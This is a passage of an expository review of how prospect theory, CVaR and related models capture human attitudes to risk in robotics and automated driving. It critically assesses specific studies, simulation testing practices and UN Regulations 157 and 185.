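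### Merging at a roundabout

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, used prospect theory to predict whether a driver entering a roundabout would merge in front of another car or wait. Using recordings of 67 pairs of cars in real traffic, they first inferred how much drivers cared about speed, smoothness and distance, and then fitted the theory's value and weighting curves to the drivers' decisions.

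The model was right 95.45 per cent of the time, compared with 81.82 per cent for a rule based on which car would reach the meeting point first. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference could come from as few as three cases. A neural network was right 97 per cent of the time when its training data included other moments from the encounters it was tested on, but only 65 per cent of the time on new encounters.

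The fitted exponent of the weighting curve was 0.67, close to the 1992 values of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This match may not support the theory, because Sun and colleagues did not know the actual chance that the other driver would give way. They estimated this chance from the two cars' arrival times with a formula they had chosen in advance. If real drivers yield more or less often than the formula implies, the fitted curve may reflect the formula's error rather than a bias.

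They also did not test a version without the probability weighting curve, so we cannot tell how much the curve improved the predictions. The worst outcome in their model is having to brake after trying to merge, so the model does not measure how drivers weigh a crash.

### Inferring a partner's attitude to risk

Kwon's robots used a model fitted to participants as a group, but a robot that meets strangers would need to infer each person's attitude to risk from their actions.

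Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that the person learns by trial and error. After each action, the person compares the outcome with what they expected and adjusts their estimate of how good the action is. A risk-neutral learner adjusts the estimate in proportion to the difference. Ratliff and Mazumdar's model first applies a value function like prospect theory's to the difference, so a disappointment can change the estimate more than an equally large pleasant surprise. An algorithm then searches for the value function that makes the recorded actions most likely.

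The standard prospect-theory curve caused numerical trouble because it is extremely steep at the reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar smoothed it slightly there, which made the search faster and more reliable.

They tested the method on artificial agents. In a grid of squares with rewards and penalties, they generated 1,000 paths for each of five kinds of agent, from risk-seeking to strongly loss averse. The fitted models reproduced each agent's most likely path. In another test, simulated ride-sharing passengers could take a ride or wait for a lower price. On average, the inferred chance of taking a ride was within about 1.3 percentage points of the true one.

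The algorithm did well in these tests, but the simulated passengers followed the same kind of model that it was fitting. Ratliff and Mazumdar also built prospect theory's value function into their method without a general probability weighting function, so the tests don't show whether the method could detect that someone overweights rare losses.

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) includes the weighting curve and also treats as unknown how many steps ahead a person reasons about the other person's reasoning. In one example, two people leave a room by different doors without bumping into each other. The method tries to infer from their movements what each person wants, how deeply they reason and how they treat risk. The more of these a modeller tries to infer together, the more combinations can explain the same movement.

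### Risk-sensitive theory of mind

In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) gave an artificial agent a way to reason about a partner whose attitude to risk it does not know, and to adapt as they work together. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want.

A simple version of the idea uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot initially assigns equal probability to its partner being cautious or bold. Cautious partners take a risky shortcut 20 per cent of the time and bold ones 70 per cent. If the partner takes the shortcut, the probability that they are bold rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or 78 per cent. If they take the detour, it falls to 27 per cent.

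In simulations, Smith and Zhang's agent coordinated better with biased partners than an agent that assumed its partner was rational. Its teams performed better, and its behaviour was more predictable and better suited to the partner's attitude to risk. The partners were simulated, so the results do not show how quickly the agent could work out a real person's attitude.

Smith and Zhang studied people in a related experiment, which they summarise in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They used prospect theory to model risk-averse and risk-seeking partners, and trained a separate robot policy for each. They then paired 38 people with either the right policy or the wrong one for seven games in which human and robot chased a target together.

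With the wrong policy, teams scored fewer points and completed fewer games, and each game took longer. Participants also rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. The wrong policy also pushed teams away from what the person wanted, so they took more risks when the person was cautious and fewer when the person was bold.

Smith and Zhang created these attitudes by telling some participants to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. They excluded eight people who did not respond as intended. The experiment shows that a robot does worse when it misjudges how its partner sees the risks, but the participants may have differed only in what they had been told, not in how they weigh known odds. The summary also includes no comparison with a robot that assumed a risk-neutral partner. Such a robot might have done better than one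 that assumed the wrong bias.

### Bracing for a push

In most of these experiments, people chose by clicking or by moving a piece in a game. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten participants instead held a handle attached to a robot and had half a second to reach a target. The robot either helped them forwards or pushed them sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a sideways push, from 10 to 90 per cent. Participants could relax beforehand or make the effort to brace against a push.

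Five people nearly always braced, however likely a push was. The other five braced more often as a push became more likely. When the chance of a push was 10 per cent, these five typically braced in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, which Lin and colleagues describe as under-reacting to an unlikely disturbance.

That conclusion does not follow from the numbers alone, because a low rate of bracing may reflect dislike of the effort rather than a distorted view of the odds. A risk-neutral person has no reason to brace exactly as often as the robot pushes. If bracing is more than a tenth as bad for that person as a failed attempt, they should never brace when the chance of a push is 10 per cent.

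Prospect theory fitted the data about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical curve with no psychological content. Prospect theory's fitted parameters also changed a lot when Lin and colleagues started the fitting from different values. In the reported curves for the five people who adjusted to the odds, the weight given to a 10 per cent chance ranges from about 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Lin and colleagues say they cannot claim that prospect theory applies directly to this task.

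The experiment shows the split between the two groups more clearly than the shape of any one person's curve. A single curve for all ten participants would have hidden that split. One person who always braced said they trusted themselves more than the robot, and another cared only about succeeding. Failed attempts did no harm and participants could try again, so the experiment cannot show how people would brace for a push that might injure them.

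### Prospect theory or CVaR?

Tung and colleagues note that engineers have used CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, to make a robot's plans cautious, not to model the people who judge them. CVaR could also model a person, with only one parameter to fit. It multiplies the probability of any loss rarer than α by 1/α, while the multiplier on the 1992 prospect theory curve keeps growing as the loss gets rarer.

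| Chance of the loss | CVaR with α = 0.25 | 1992 loss curve | Prelec's curve with the same exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 8.4 | 22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 35 | 450 |

The last column uses a different weighting formula, which Drazen Prelec published in 1998. Tung and colleagues used it with the 1992 exponents for their artificial users. The two formulas almost agree at a probability of 10 per cent but differ by a factor of 13 at 1 in 100,000, so an engineer's choice between them, even if made for convenience, affects how much weight a simulated driver gives to a rare crash.

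The experiments with people do not clearly favour either model. CVaR predicts that people will build the stable tower, as most did, while prospect theory with the 1992 parameters does not. But CVaR counts only the worst outcomes, so it cannot explain why most maze players gave up 2 certain points for a 5 per cent chance of 25. Prospect theory can, because it overweights rare prizes as well as rare losses.

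Researchers could compare the two models without using rare events. If a person faces a 30 per cent chance of losing 1,000 seconds, the worst quarter of cases are all losses, so CVaR with α = 0.25 predicts that the person will give up as much as 1,000 seconds to avoid the risk. With the 1992 weights alone, the predicted limit is about 330 seconds. It would favour CVaR if people's limits stopped rising once a loss became fairly likely, and prospect theory if they kept rising up to near certainty.

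Choices at lower probabilities would provide a second test. A researcher could ask a person how much time they would give up to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a given loss, then a 0.1 per cent chance and a 0.01 per cent chance of the same loss. Each answer should be a tenth of the one before under CVaR, but about a fifth under the 1992 curve.

The models also treat unavoidable delays differently. *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024) points out that prospect theory lacks translation invariance, which every coherent risk measure has. By the 1992 formulas, a driver would give up at most 8.3 seconds to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 seconds. If a closed road adds 60 seconds to every option, and the driver still counts that minute as a loss, the limit rises to 10.5 seconds. CVaR with α = 0.25 gives a limit of 20 seconds in both cases.

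Some drivers have never crashed and therefore give crashes too little weight. CVaR does not fit them because it cannot represent optimism, and prospect theory in its usual form does not fit them either. Prospect theory can underweight rare losses if the exponent of its weighting curve is above 1, but Kwon and colleagues limit the exponent to at most 1, as do Sun and colleagues. A robot using either group's model could learn that a person is cautious about rare losses, but not that the person ignores them.

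## How should machines plan and be tested around people whose attitudes to risk differ?

An automated car can underestimate or overestimate a person's caution. A person who is more cautious than the car predicted brakes earlier and refuses gaps that the car left for them. A person who is less cautious than predicted takes gaps that the car predicted they would refuse.

### What each error does on the road

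Suppose an automated car follows a human driver towards a traffic light at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), with a headway of 0.8 seconds. The light turns yellow, and the car's risk-neutral model predicts that the driver will carry on, but the driver brakes to a stop. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the automated car stops in time only if it starts braking within 0.8 seconds of the driver. A computer can react faster, but not if it first waits to see whether the driver is only hesitating. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the automated car hits the stopped car at about 15 kilometres an hour.

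Unexpected caution can also cause a standoff. An automated car slows down to let a waiting driver turn in front of it, but the driver wants a larger gap and stays put. Each then waits for the other, and traffic builds up behind them.

An unexpectedly bold driver is dangerous when an automated car has made no allowance for one. Suppose the car is 3.5 seconds from a junction where a driver is waiting to turn across its path, and the turn takes 3 seconds. The typical driver needs a gap of about 4.1 seconds, so the car predicts that this one will wait, and keeps its speed. If the driver turns anyway, they clear the car's path with half a second to spare. If the car had slowed by 10 per cent as a precaution, the margin would have been 0.9 seconds, and the car would have reached the junction 0.4 seconds later.

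A planner that relies on other people to yield is especially unsafe around bold drivers. Suppose an automated car merges at 20 metres a second, 15 metres ahead of a driver doing 25. If the driver brakes gently after a second, at 2 metres per second squared, the cars never come closer than about 4 metres. If the driver holds their speed, the cars touch after three seconds unless the automated car speeds up. To avoid contact, it must accelerate at 0.8 metres per second squared if it starts at once, 2.5 if it waits two seconds for the driver to yield, and 5 if it waits two and a half. Few cars already travelling at 20 metres a second can accelerate at 5. Bold drivers may also have avoided crashes because other people braked, so their experience gives them no reason to expect trouble from a car that won't.

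Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, note that a driver going straight on may change speed to stop an oncoming car from turning, or slow down to let it turn. Many models of such encounters assume that both drivers choose perfectly and know how the other will choose. Lian and colleagues instead apply the noisily rational formula to both drivers, so that each allows for the other's mistakes. This spreads the forecast over more responses, but as with a single driver, noise cannot represent a different attitude to risk.

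### Treating every driver as risk-neutral

Chandra, Wang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, measured how wrong a planner's forecasts become when it gives all human drivers a fixed, neutral tolerance for risk. Their own planner gives each driver a number r and scores an uncertain cost as

(1 ÷ r) × ln(average of exp(r × cost)).

A positive r makes a driver cautious and a negative r makes them bold. As r approaches zero, the score approaches the average cost. For a 10 per cent chance of a cost of 10, the score is 2.5 when r is 0.2, 1 when the driver is risk-neutral and 0.45 when r is −0.2. This is expected utility with an exponential curve, so the model assumes that no driver overweights or underweights probabilities.

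To estimate r, a program scores how aggressively a car is driven over five seconds, based on signs such as speeding, overtaking and changing lanes. Chandra and colleagues generated drives with values of r from −5 to 5 and fitted a straight line relating the aggression score to r. They then had a person drive a simulated car with a keyboard and used the line to convert that person's score into a value of r. In a second simulator, the planner used such values to work out how two cars would handle a merge.

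The error they measured is the difference between the closest distance the neutral planner expected and the distance that resulted. It was at most 0.0425 metres, or 10 per cent. According to Chandra and colleagues, an automated car that assumes other drivers are risk-neutral may stray too close to an aggressive driver, or get into a brief deadlock with a conservative one while each waits for the other to move.

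Four centimetres is a small error, and Chandra and colleagues do not report how often it would lead to a crash or how long the deadlocks last. The human driver affected the merge only through r, so nobody reacted to the automated car in real time. The method also assumes that aggressive drivers tolerate more risk, but some may believe that a crash is unlikely. The study therefore shows that assuming risk neutrality changes a planner's forecasts, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the assumption does.

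### Keeping several attitudes in mind

A car can assign a probability to each attitude to risk, instead of assuming one, and update these probabilities from behaviour, as Smith and Zhang's agent did with its partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of drivers are bold and let a merging car in half the time, while the rest are cautious and let it in 98 per cent of the time. The automated car therefore starts with an 88 per cent chance of being let in. When it indicates, bold drivers speed up 60 per cent of the time and cautious ones 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise they ease off. If the car treats this reaction only as evidence of the driver's attitude, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the driver is bold at 60 per cent after speeding up and 10 per cent after easing off. The forecast chance of being let in then falls to 69 per cent in the first case and rises to 93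 per cent in the second.

| What the car has seen | Chance that the driver is bold | Chance that the driver will not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 11.6% |
| The driver speeds up | 60% | 30.8% |
| The driver eases off | 10% | 6.8% |
| The driver eases off twice | 4.7% | 4.3% |

A planner that uses only the most likely attitude initially treats the driver as cautious, and so puts the probability of a refusal at only 2 per cent. Averaging over both attitudes gives a probability almost six times as high.

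A car can gently test how another driver responds by indicating, or by creeping forward at a junction, before it commits to a manoeuvre. This takes time, so it is worth doing only if the response could change what the car does next.

A more careful planner prepares for the worst plausible attitude. It treats the driver as bold until the probability of boldness falls below some limit, say 5 per cent. In the example, the driver has to ease off twice before the car merges. This amounts to using a coherent risk measure for the car's own plan, with one probability distribution for each attitude that is still plausible. The car is safer among bold drivers but keeps the cautious majority waiting. If the uncertainty lasts long enough, the planner may find no acceptable plan and the car may stop, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

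The attitudes that matter most may be the hardest to learn, so a car that watches real people may learn their harmless habits long before their dangerous ones. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who planned their routes while paying attention to only some of the objects on the road. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. From 125 drives by each driver, their program estimated the tendency to overlook cones more accurately than the tendency to overlook parked cars. Noticing a parked car is so valuable that even drivers biased against noticing one usually do, and they then drive like everyone else.

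### What caution costs in delay and computation

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, built a planner that combines an updated belief about the other driver, gentle probing and a margin for bad outcomes. The belief starts as a wide bell curve over a single number that runs from cooperative to aggressive. At each step the planner compares the other car's movement with its forecast, shifts the curve accordingly and narrows it.

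The width of the curve controls both how much the car probes and how much room it keeps. Wang and colleagues define "clarity" as

1 ÷ (1 + variance of the curve),

so a variance of 1 gives a clarity of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.8. The planner adds a penalty for low clarity to the cost of each plan, which favours movements that will reveal more about the driver. The penalty shrinks as clarity approaches 1, so the car stops probing without needing a separate rule that tells it when to stop. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra cost the planner accepts for information is at most a fixed weight times one minus the clarity, plus any error in solving for the best plan.

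For safety, the planner considers the average clearance in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which is CVaR applied to distance. If clearance follows a bell curve, this average is the expected clearance minus 2.06 standard deviations. With an expected clearance of 5 metres from the other vehicle and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the worst cases average 0.9 metres. If more information halves the standard deviation, they average 2.9 metres. The planner also requires a larger clearance when it has less information about the driver. It can break this requirement, but doing so incurs a penalty.

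Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed. They ran 2,880 simulations of merges and junctions without traffic lights, with drivers ranging from cooperative to aggressive.

| Planner | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its best estimate | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 seconds |
| Keeps a fixed margin for bad outcomes | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 seconds |
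| Probes, without an adaptive margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 seconds |
| Full version | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 seconds |

The planner that used only its best estimate was the fastest and crashed the most. The full version succeeded most often, but it had about 0.4 more crashes per 100 runs than the fixed margin. The fixed margin took 2.3 seconds longer per run, or roughly ten minutes of delay for each crash avoided. Almost anyone would accept that delay to avoid a crash, so on these two figures the fixed margin is the better choice. The argument for the full version is that fewer of its runs ended in neither success nor a crash (6.2 per cent, against 12.8 per cent with the fixed margin), which matters because a car stuck at the end of a slip road is also a hazard.

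In a separate comparison with four existing planners, the full version had slightly fewer collisions than any of the others. It crashed in 6 of 500 merges and 7 of 500 junction crossings, against 7 and 8 for the next-best planner. That planner was also faster, taking 0.08 seconds to compute a plan for merges and 0.26 for junctions, while the full version took 0.32 and 0.65. The simulation used 0.1-second steps, so the full version is too slow to replan at every step. Wang and colleagues list faster computation as future work.

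These collision rates are far higher than those of real traffic, so they are useful only for comparing planners. The simulated drivers also kept the same attitude to risk throughout each encounter, whereas real drivers may grow impatient, or become bolder when they notice the automated car hesitating.

### Predicting a person's weights without adopting them

An automated car can predict how heavily a person weighs a crash without using the same weight in its own planning. The planner that Chandra and colleagues built has a separate risk number for each human driver and for the automated car, so it can predict that a nervous driver will brake early and still use different weights to choose the car's manoeuvre. Even if a car can also forecast how heavily a passenger weighs a crash, its designer must still decide whether the car should use that weight.

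Designers have good reasons to make a car copy its passenger's attitude to risk. Fear during a ride is unpleasant even if no crash follows, and the passenger is one of the people a crash would hurt. Other drivers may also find it easier to anticipate a car that leaves the gaps a person would leave. A designer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone's extra caution is a mistake or a considered dislike of danger, so overriding it may mean overriding what the person really wants.

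But people often don't give a crash one fixed weight that a machine could copy. The same person may give it too much weight after reading the odds and too little after years of uneventful trips. No one has measured these weights at the odds of a real crash either, so a designer who wanted to copy people would have to guess.

A car that copied a bold passenger's attitude to risk would also put other people at risk. A cyclist beside the car has not agreed to the level of risk the passenger accepts, and would suffer more than the passenger in a collision.

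Overweighting the chance of a crash can be wasteful too, especially for a company that runs many cars. In the opening example, following closely carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash as bad as 1,000,000 lost seconds, and hanging back takes 20 seconds longer. Over 100 million trips, hanging back would prevent about 1,000 crashes, worth a billion seconds, but would lose two billion seconds in delays. One driver's losses may never match the average, but a large fleet's will come close to it every year. If a billion seconds seems too little for 1,000 crashes, the remedy is to count each crash as a greater loss, using a figure that regulators and the public can see and dispute. Inflating the probability of a crash has the same effect on this choice but hides the judgement.

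Most of these objections concern the odds, so a designer can still take the passenger's fear into account. The designer can treat unease as a harm in its own right and have the car keep a larger gap than the chance of a crash alone would justify, while using the best available estimates of the chance that anyone will be injured.

### Simulated road users who cannot crash

Developers test much of this in simulation, where the results depend on how the simulated people behave. Many car-following models rule out collisions by construction. In a model that Peter Gipps published in 1981, drivers choose a speed from which they could still stop if the car ahead braked hard. If both cars brake at the same rate b, the highest safe speed is

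v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + u² + 2bg),

where τ is the driver's reaction time, u is the speed of the car ahead and g is the gap between them. When the two speeds are equal, this reduces to g = vτ, so the headway is never shorter than the reaction time.

Suppose an automated car is so cautious that it brakes hard for a plastic bag. In a simulator where the driver behind always stops in time, the test records a short delay and no crash. On a real road, drivers often follow too closely, and some would hit the car. Such a simulator therefore makes excessive caution look almost harmless.

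Simulated drivers that learn from recordings have a different weakness. In behaviour cloning, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as the simplest and most widely used form of imitation, a program learns to reproduce a recorded driver's action in each situation. It minimises its average error over the recordings, so very rare situations have almost no influence on what it learns. At one police-recorded crash per 300,000 miles and an average speed of 30 miles an hour, a driver has such a crash about once in 10,000 hours, so a thousand hours of recordings would contain 0.1 crashes on average.

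Imitation works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the recorded ones, as Banerjee and colleagues point out. An automated car that follows unusually closely or leaves very large gaps creates situations that the recordings may not include. The simulated drivers' reactions are then extrapolations, and nothing in the data ensures that they reflect how people treat a serious risk. Replaying recorded traffic avoids this, but then the other cars do not react to the automated car at all.

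Developers could instead simulate people with different attitudes to risk, including some who ignore a rare danger and some who dread it, and report the results for each group separately. If a car crashes in 1 per cent of encounters with bold drivers and never with anyone else, and bold drivers make up 5 per cent of the population, the overall crash rate is only 0.05 per cent.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

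Regulators also need a model of a person to decide how well an automated car should drive. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. It has 57 parties, according to United Nations records. It requires the system to avoid collisions at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. An annex describes two simulated drivers that authorities can use as guidance on which collisions such a driver could have prevented.

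One driver model, the fixed-delay driver, ignores a car in the next lane until it moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. The fixed-delay driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and its braking always builds up to 7.6 metres per second squared.

The other, the fuzzy driver, predicts the paths of nearby cars and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first and at up to 6 metres per second squared if a crash seems imminent. It is named after fuzzy logic, which grades a situation as more or less dangerous instead of safe or unsafe. Neither simulated driver makes a choice under risk, because neither weighs the time lost by braking against the chance and severity of a crash. Neither model has a parameter for how much the driver minds crashing.

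The fixed-delay driver copes worst with sudden manoeuvres because its delay never changes. If another car, 1.8 metres wide, drifts sideways at 0.5 metres a second from the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the fixed-delay driver starts braking. If it swerves at 1.5 metres a second, it is already 1.25 metres over when the braking starts.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes in which a slower car cut in. The recordings came from an American study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Olleja and colleagues removed each volunteer's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let one of the simulated drivers take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 encounters would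 have ended in a crash.

| | Volunteers | Fixed-delay driver | Fuzzy driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking, compared with the volunteer | – | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Encounters without braking | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The fuzzy driver avoided every crash, but in five encounters it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

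These errors could make the standard too lenient or too strict. If the fixed-delay driver crashes, an authority may excuse an automated car for a collision that ordinary people avoid. The fuzzy driver may avoid a crash only because it has already braked for a harmless wobble, so an authority that relied on it could blame an automated car for a collision that no careful person would have prevented.

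Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was more like average or slightly worse drivers than careful ones. But they left out encounters that involved distraction or in which the volunteer steered away. All 38 encounters they included were cut-ins, so the results may not hold for other emergencies.

Even a perfect reference driver would not represent the people around the automated car. In these simulations, the car cutting in followed its recorded path whatever happened behind it. A real driver might notice the danger and turn back, or keep going because they expect others to brake.

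### The rules at the end of 2026

A broader regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems in general but is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reports that it requires these systems to match or exceed a competent human driver. It also requires manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible and to monitor their vehicles on the road. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, one proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already have approval under No. 185.

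Regulators are also working on guidance about how far an automated car may rely on other people to give way. The draft regulation restricts unreasonable disruption of traffic, which could count against a car that causes standoffs. A British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal interactions are allowed even when others have to adjust their speed, as when a car joins from a slip road. An automated car may therefore rely on some cooperation, but its planner still needs a fallback for when a driver refuses to give way.

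In the United States, NHTSA is updating guidance that remains voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists its comment period as open until 31 July 2027.

The new UN regulation allows for better models of people. Proposed guidance for it, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers compare their cars with a reference driver, judge the cars' behaviour directly or do both, without presuming that either approach is better. Manufacturers would have to explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and select and interpret any data on real drivers appropriately. Better data for such comparisons already exist, since the American study that supplied the 38 near-crashes recorded 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in all.
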